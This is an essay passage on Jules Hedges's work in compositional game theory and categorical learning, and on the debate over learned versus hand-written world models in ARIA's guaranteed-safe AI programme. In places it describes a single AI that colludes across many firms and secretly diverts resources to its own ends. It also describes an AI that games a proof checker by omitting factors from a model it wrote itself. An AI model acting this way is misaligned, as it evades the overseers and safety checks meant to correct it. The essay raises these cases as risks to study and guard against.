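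Its plan was to find out by simulating such markets with open games, the basic components of compositional game theory. An open game is a part of a game that can be connected to other parts. It takes in what a player can observe and outputs the player's choice, while payoffs come back from the rest of the market. For any given surroundings, it also specifies which strategies the players inside would have no reason to change. The surroundings matter because a price that makes sense against one rival may be foolish against another. Modellers can then connect open games for, say, an airline, a fuel supplier and a booking site. Hedges has worked on open games since at least 2016, and others have taken up the work. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025), for example, cites both the early papers and Hedges's software.

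The software lets a modeller choose how each player makes decisions. Normally every player gets a standard optimiser, but the institute had also connected a Q-learning program and expected that a language model could easily take its place. A modeller could then run the same market with ten separate models and again with one model playing all ten firms, and compare the prices. The institute wanted to give such results to the people drafting AI regulation, who it thought had very little evidence. It said its models were no more accurate than other people's but were a hundred times faster and cheaper to build, so modellers could correct them more often.

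The institute also hoped to learn some general facts about how AI systems behave in markets, with more confidence than simulations allow. It saw a realistic chance of this because compositional game theory and parts of machine learning have closely related foundations, but it had no such result to report. Much of the post's last part discusses a case where a proof would be especially welcome, in which a single AI with its own goal controls many firms' decisions and could collude with itself. The institute thought such a system could cause a deep recession, but considered it much worse if the system quietly diverted resources to its own ends for years. This could go unnoticed because complex supply chains already hide things as large as modern slavery.

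In an undated summary for a Foresight Institute talk, Hedges said that the field lacked people and money, and that its tools were still too intimidating for the experts who were supposed to use them. Hedges added that some of the mathematics was unfinished, including the part that handles games that branch on a random number with infinitely many possible values.

The institute also has a commercial interest in algorithmic pricing. CyberCat Institute (2025) reported that its game software had become a profitable company, 20squares, and that its network had produced a pricing engine, with an international airline as the first major client. This work gives its members practical knowledge of algorithmic pricing. But people in the network now sell the kind of product whose risks the institute proposed to study, which is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat its findings on collusion.

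### People change their minds

A preference that no amount of learning can alter is only desirable if the designer chose well and the choice stays right. In *AI of Theseus*, an undated proposal, Zargham and Hedges observe that people's values change, and that an institution which cannot change with them will eventually have to be replaced. They add that an AI system never observes everything that matters, because much of what people want is private, and the system cannot react to what it doesn't observe. So people need to be able to change the system while it is running.

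Their model is simple. An AI system with settings φ receives an input x and returns an output y. People who see the result judge whether it was acceptable, partly on the basis of things they know but could not put into words. A mechanism g collects these judgements as a record E and uses them to update the settings:

φ⁺ = g(φ, E)

The research question is which g to use. If the system changes after every complaint, people can game it, or it may swing back and forth, as a content filter would if half its users found it too strict and the other half too lax. If it changes only at fixed intervals, it will lag behind its users and sometimes waste computation on unneeded updates. Zargham and Hedges wanted to find mechanisms that are stable in the control engineer's sense, meaning that bounded inputs cannot produce unbounded swings. They also wanted to protect minorities, whose complaints can easily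 be lost when all complaints are averaged.

This is hard to reconcile with invariant preferences. If φ is the weights of a network whose preferences are the same for every setting of its weights, no choice of g can change those preferences, however many people object. The two ideas are compatible if the designer fixes only a few preferences, such as avoiding overloads or accepting correction, and leaves the rest open to revision. Somebody would then have to decide which preferences to fix, and get them right before training starts.

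## Should the world model be written by people or learned?

Hedges's one known comment on Dalrymple's project is in the March 2024 CyberCat Institute post on invariant preferences. An agent that cannot see everything has to act on its own model of the world, so even a network with the right preferences can be unsafe if its model is inaccurate. People could write the model and impose it on the agent, which the post describes as a big part of ARIA's plan and as "an absolutely monumental task of industrial-scale ontology". Hedges was "more bullish" on learning the model by provably accurate reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

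The comment is two sentences long, and Hedges adds that other people may see it differently. Hedges supports it only by saying that reinforcement learning researchers have long worked on accurate world models, starting with "off-policy" methods, which separate exploring the world from exploiting what the agent already knows. This argument is thin, because Q-learning is off-policy but learns only a table of long-run rewards. A proof that a power line will not overload needs a prediction of the load, which that table doesn't contain.

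### The case for models that people can read

Hedges's description makes ARIA's side sound more rigid than it was. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 2, a machine learns a range of cause-and-effect models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to the ones scientists already trust. Level 3 requires experts to audit the models in full, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

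They think hand-written models show the modeller's assumptions most clearly, and they point to existing ones for aircraft controllers and epidemics. But they accept that nobody may be able to write an accurate enough model of an economy or an ecosystem by hand, in which case a machine has to learn it. One system can also combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser model of its customers. So the disagreement is mainly about whether people must be able to read the model.

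ARIA has good reasons to want that. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wants scientists and officials to use AI for modelling without giving up control to "black boxes". People and AI systems would write the models together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text. Once a machine checks the proofs, what people still have to trust is mostly the specifications and assumptions, so they should spend their time reading those. Myers's theory project had a similar aim. In its description, which Baez reproduced, experts, other interested parties and software jointly design an "explainable and auditable model" of the place where an AI system will work. If such a model leaves out the losses on a power line, an engineer can find and correct the text responsible, but a trained network has no such text to correct.

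### Running a model backwards

A month before the comment on ARIA, Hedges published another CyberCat Institute post, based on a talk about joint work with Toby Smithe. Its mathematics probably explains the confidence in learning. The basic object is a Markov kernel, which gives the probability of each output for each possible input.

Take a transformer that has a fault with probability 0.1. It runs hot with probability 0.9 if it is faulty and 0.2 if it is not. An alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if it is hot and 0.1 if it is cool. Joining the two kernels means adding up over the temperatures in between:

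P(alarm if faulty) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(alarm if sound) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

An operator who hears the alarm wants to know how likely a fault is. Working this out is called Bayesian inversion, and it requires a prior, the probability assigned to a fault before the alarm, which here is 0.1. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.289, so by Bayes' rule the chance of a fault given the alarm is 0.073 ÷ 0.289, or 25.3%.

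The operator can also get there in two steps. The transformer is hot 27% of the time, so after an alarm it is hot with probability 0.27 × 0.8 ÷ 0.289, or 74.7%. A hot transformer is faulty with probability 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or one in three, and a cool one with probability 0.01 ÷ 0.73, or 1.4%. Putting these together gives

0.747 × 0.333 + 0.253 × 0.014 = 0.253,

which is the same 25.3%. The general rule is

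(φ ; ψ)†_π = ψ†_(π;φ) ; φ†_π

where φ is the kernel from fault to temperature, ψ is the kernel from temperature to alarm, π is the prior, the semicolon means "and then", and † marks an inverse. Hedges conjectured the rule in 2019 and Smithe proved it a few months later, though Hedges thinks a few people already knew it.

The rule closely resembles the one that trains neural networks, where corrections pass back through the last layer first. Each layer needs the values that reached it on the way forward, just as each inverse here needs the prior that reached it. If the alarm's designer assumed that transformers are hot 50% of the time instead of 27%, the two steps would give 29.8%.

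An inverse is itself a kernel, so it can also take uncertain evidence. If a technician ends up 60% sure that the alarm sounded, the chance of a fault is 0.6 × 25.3% + 0.4 × 3.8%, or 16.7%. A different method treats the technician's report as evidence that favours an alarm by 3 to 2, and gives 11.9%. Hedges provisionally prefers the first method because it fits the chain rule, and did not know how the second would fit.

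This arithmetic is easy with a few temperatures, but exact inversion becomes infeasible with thousands of interacting quantities. Hedges would train a neural network for each part to approximate its inverse, using a loss that reaches zero when the approximation matches the exact answer, and then join the networks by the chain rule. Hedges was surprised to learn that existing probabilistic programming languages do not work this way.

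### Two conjectures about learning in parts

Suppose the probabilities in the example stay fixed and two networks learn the inverses. One infers the temperature from the alarm, and the other infers the fault from the temperature. The fault network trains on temperatures that the temperature network infers, so at first its training data has the wrong mixture of hot and cool. It is easy to prove that both networks end up correct if the temperature network finishes training first. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that they also end up correct if they train at the same time, which would let many computers share the work.

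The conjecture is very plausible in an example this small. One in three hot transformers is faulty however often they appear in training, so the wrong mixture of training examples only slows learning. The conjecture is harder to judge for a network that cannot represent every answer exactly, because the mixture then affects which mistakes the network makes.

Hedges and Smithe expect problems when the system also learns the forward predictions, because each inverse then depends on predictions that are still changing. They suspect that the combined inference can end up wrong even when the predictions become accurate and the world stays the same.

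A cruder failure shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a system is given the 10% fault rate but observes only the alarm, and initially assigns zero probability to the transformer being hot. It attributes every alarm to a cool transformer and estimates that cool transformers set off the alarm 28.9% of the time, and nothing it observes corrects the error. It predicts perfectly how often the alarm will sound, but it treats the alarm as unrelated to faults, so after an alarm it still puts the chance of a fault at 10%.

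Suppose the specification requires a shutdown whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. A controller that ignores the alarm provably meets this specification in the learned model, but on the real transformer it breaks the rule at every alarm. Opening up a few transformers after an alarm would expose the mistake, but collecting more alarm data would not. Anyone who bases a safety claim on a learned model therefore has to check the probabilities it assigns to hidden quantities as well as its forecasts of visible ones.

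Hedges also saw a hopeful side to the second conjecture. Intelligence and creativity might come from interactions that analysing each part separately wouldn't predict. Hedges makes clear that this is speculation, but if true, it would be bad news for guaranteed-safe AI, because the most capable systems would be the ones that nobody could analyse by combining analyses of their parts.

Nobody seems to have settled either conjecture. Smithe (2023), in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, identified a related obstacle, which is that the errors of the parts do not generally add up to the error of the whole, because joining two kernels averages away the value in between. Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, keep that value, so the joined model reports the temperature along with the alarm. They prove the chain rule for such models and explain how to optimise each part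 locally, but leave the software for later. With the temperature kept, the errors do add up, and their sum is an upper limit on the error about the fault alone. That limit would be useful in a safety case, but the error is still relative to a given model, and the never-hot model would pass.

### What "provably accurate" would take

*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, by Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, came out soon after the comment on ARIA. It shows that several major families of learning algorithm share a two-way structure, in which a policy goes forwards and corrections come back. This may make the algorithms easier to compare or combine, but the paper does not supply the missing proof.

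The paper states only one convergence result, an old one about calculating values. If there are finitely many states and the agent discounts future rewards, repeating the standard update converges to the correct long-run values from any starting guess. With a discount factor of 0.9, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, so 44 passes leave less than 1% of it. The values are correct for the transition probabilities used in the calculation, but the theorem does not establish that those probabilities match the world. The paper leaves a more general convergence guarantee to future work.

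Data alone is a slow way to get the accuracy that a safety case needs. If n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The grid described earlier needed an hourly overload risk of at most 1.14 in a million. Establishing that by observation alone would take about 2.6 million hours, or 300 years, without an overload. Observing 300 grids for one year would also be enough, but only if the grids were alike and the future resembled that year.

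A written model avoids much of this wait because it uses physics that people have tested elsewhere. The designer of a learning system can build in the same physics, but then people have written part of the model.

Hedges's optimism about learning went well beyond world models. In the February post, Hedges identified as a "hardcore connectionist", someone who thinks that intelligence comes from networks of learned units and that hand-written symbols and rules have no essential role. Hedges expected a combination of deep learning, approximate Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning to be enough for general intelligence, and saw no other plausible route. Hedges presented all this as a "hot take" and wrote that none of their collaborators was as optimistic. The view was far from much of ARIA's theory track, which consisted largely of designing symbolic languages. Even so, the chain rule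 only helps with a model whose parts are already known, so in the example somebody has to specify that heat comes between the fault and the alarm.

The proposed system would also treat its predictions as commands, an idea that Hedges credits to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. For example, the prediction "my arm will rise", sent to the arm's muscles, lifts the arm. This complicates any test of accuracy, because the system can make its own predictions true. A battery controller that predicts a load of 8 megawatts on a power line can charge until the load reaches 8, so a low error may reflect a good model or merely a lot of control over the load.

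### Can anyone show that a model matches the world?

No proof can show this, because a proof is about symbols. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay, uses the Perseverance landing on Mars as an example. Engineers verified properties of the lander's software, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that its circuits would work. The essay reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

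The essay argues that the worst threats from AI are the hardest to model because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A critic replied that nobody had proposed to simulate a body. The original proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which is a much narrower task. The reply is fair, but this guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

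The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving an AI system safe in a world model moves the problem to convincing everyone that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. I have no good answer to this defence of writing models down, but the beliefs may still be false.

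They also reply that an AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so if such systems are possible, accurate models are too. This supports Hedges more than ARIA, because the accurate model would be the one the AI had learned, and people might not be able to read it. An attacker's model also has to be right about only one plan, whereas a safety case has to cover everything the specification mentions.

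A cautious modeller can specify a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. Suppose a power line can carry 10 megawatts, and the model assumes the neighbours draw at most 9. A prover can then certify that the battery can always charge safely at 1 megawatt. If the model assumes they may draw up to 10, the prover cannot certify any charging. Wider ranges make the model more likely to be true but the controller less useful. This approach also works for learned models, provided the learned ranges reflect the real uncertainty, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations.

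Ammann's thesis adds monitoring during use to check whether observations still fit the model. For the transformer, the correct model predicts about 29 alarms in 100 independent checks, so 45 would be a strong sign that something had changed. The never-hot model predicts the same number, so this monitoring could not distinguish it from the correct model. Distinguishing them would require occasional inspections, whether people wrote the model or it was learned.

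### When AI writes the proofs

Since Hedges made the comment, AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that nobody has to trust the AI to write valid proofs, because a small proof checker rejects invalid ones and the AI has to try again.

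The same now works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, which is also modelled.

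This is strong evidence for written models in computing. But a RISC-V chip is unusually easy to model, because its makers build it to match a written specification. The weather and a city's electricity customers have no such specification. The guarantee is also narrow, since a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point is hard to dispute. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases. That protection is lost if the AI also writes the model and nobody audits it, because the AI could make a proof easy by leaving out a factor such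 as heat.

AI can help to write world models, which makes Hedges's "monumental task" less daunting than it was in 2024, but people would still have to read them. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines about Fermat's theorem, because the theorem itself is one sentence and the checker verifies the rest. A world model has no such short statement that people could check instead. At 500 lines a day, one auditor would need 26,000 working days, or about a century, to read a 13-million-line model.

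It is probably most practical for people and AI to write the structure in parts short enough to audit, and for machines to learn the quantities that nobody knows how to write down. Inspectors would then have to measure the error in each part. A power grid would be a much better test of this than a software library, but ARIA is starting with cybersecurity and plans to take on energy systems only as its tools mature.
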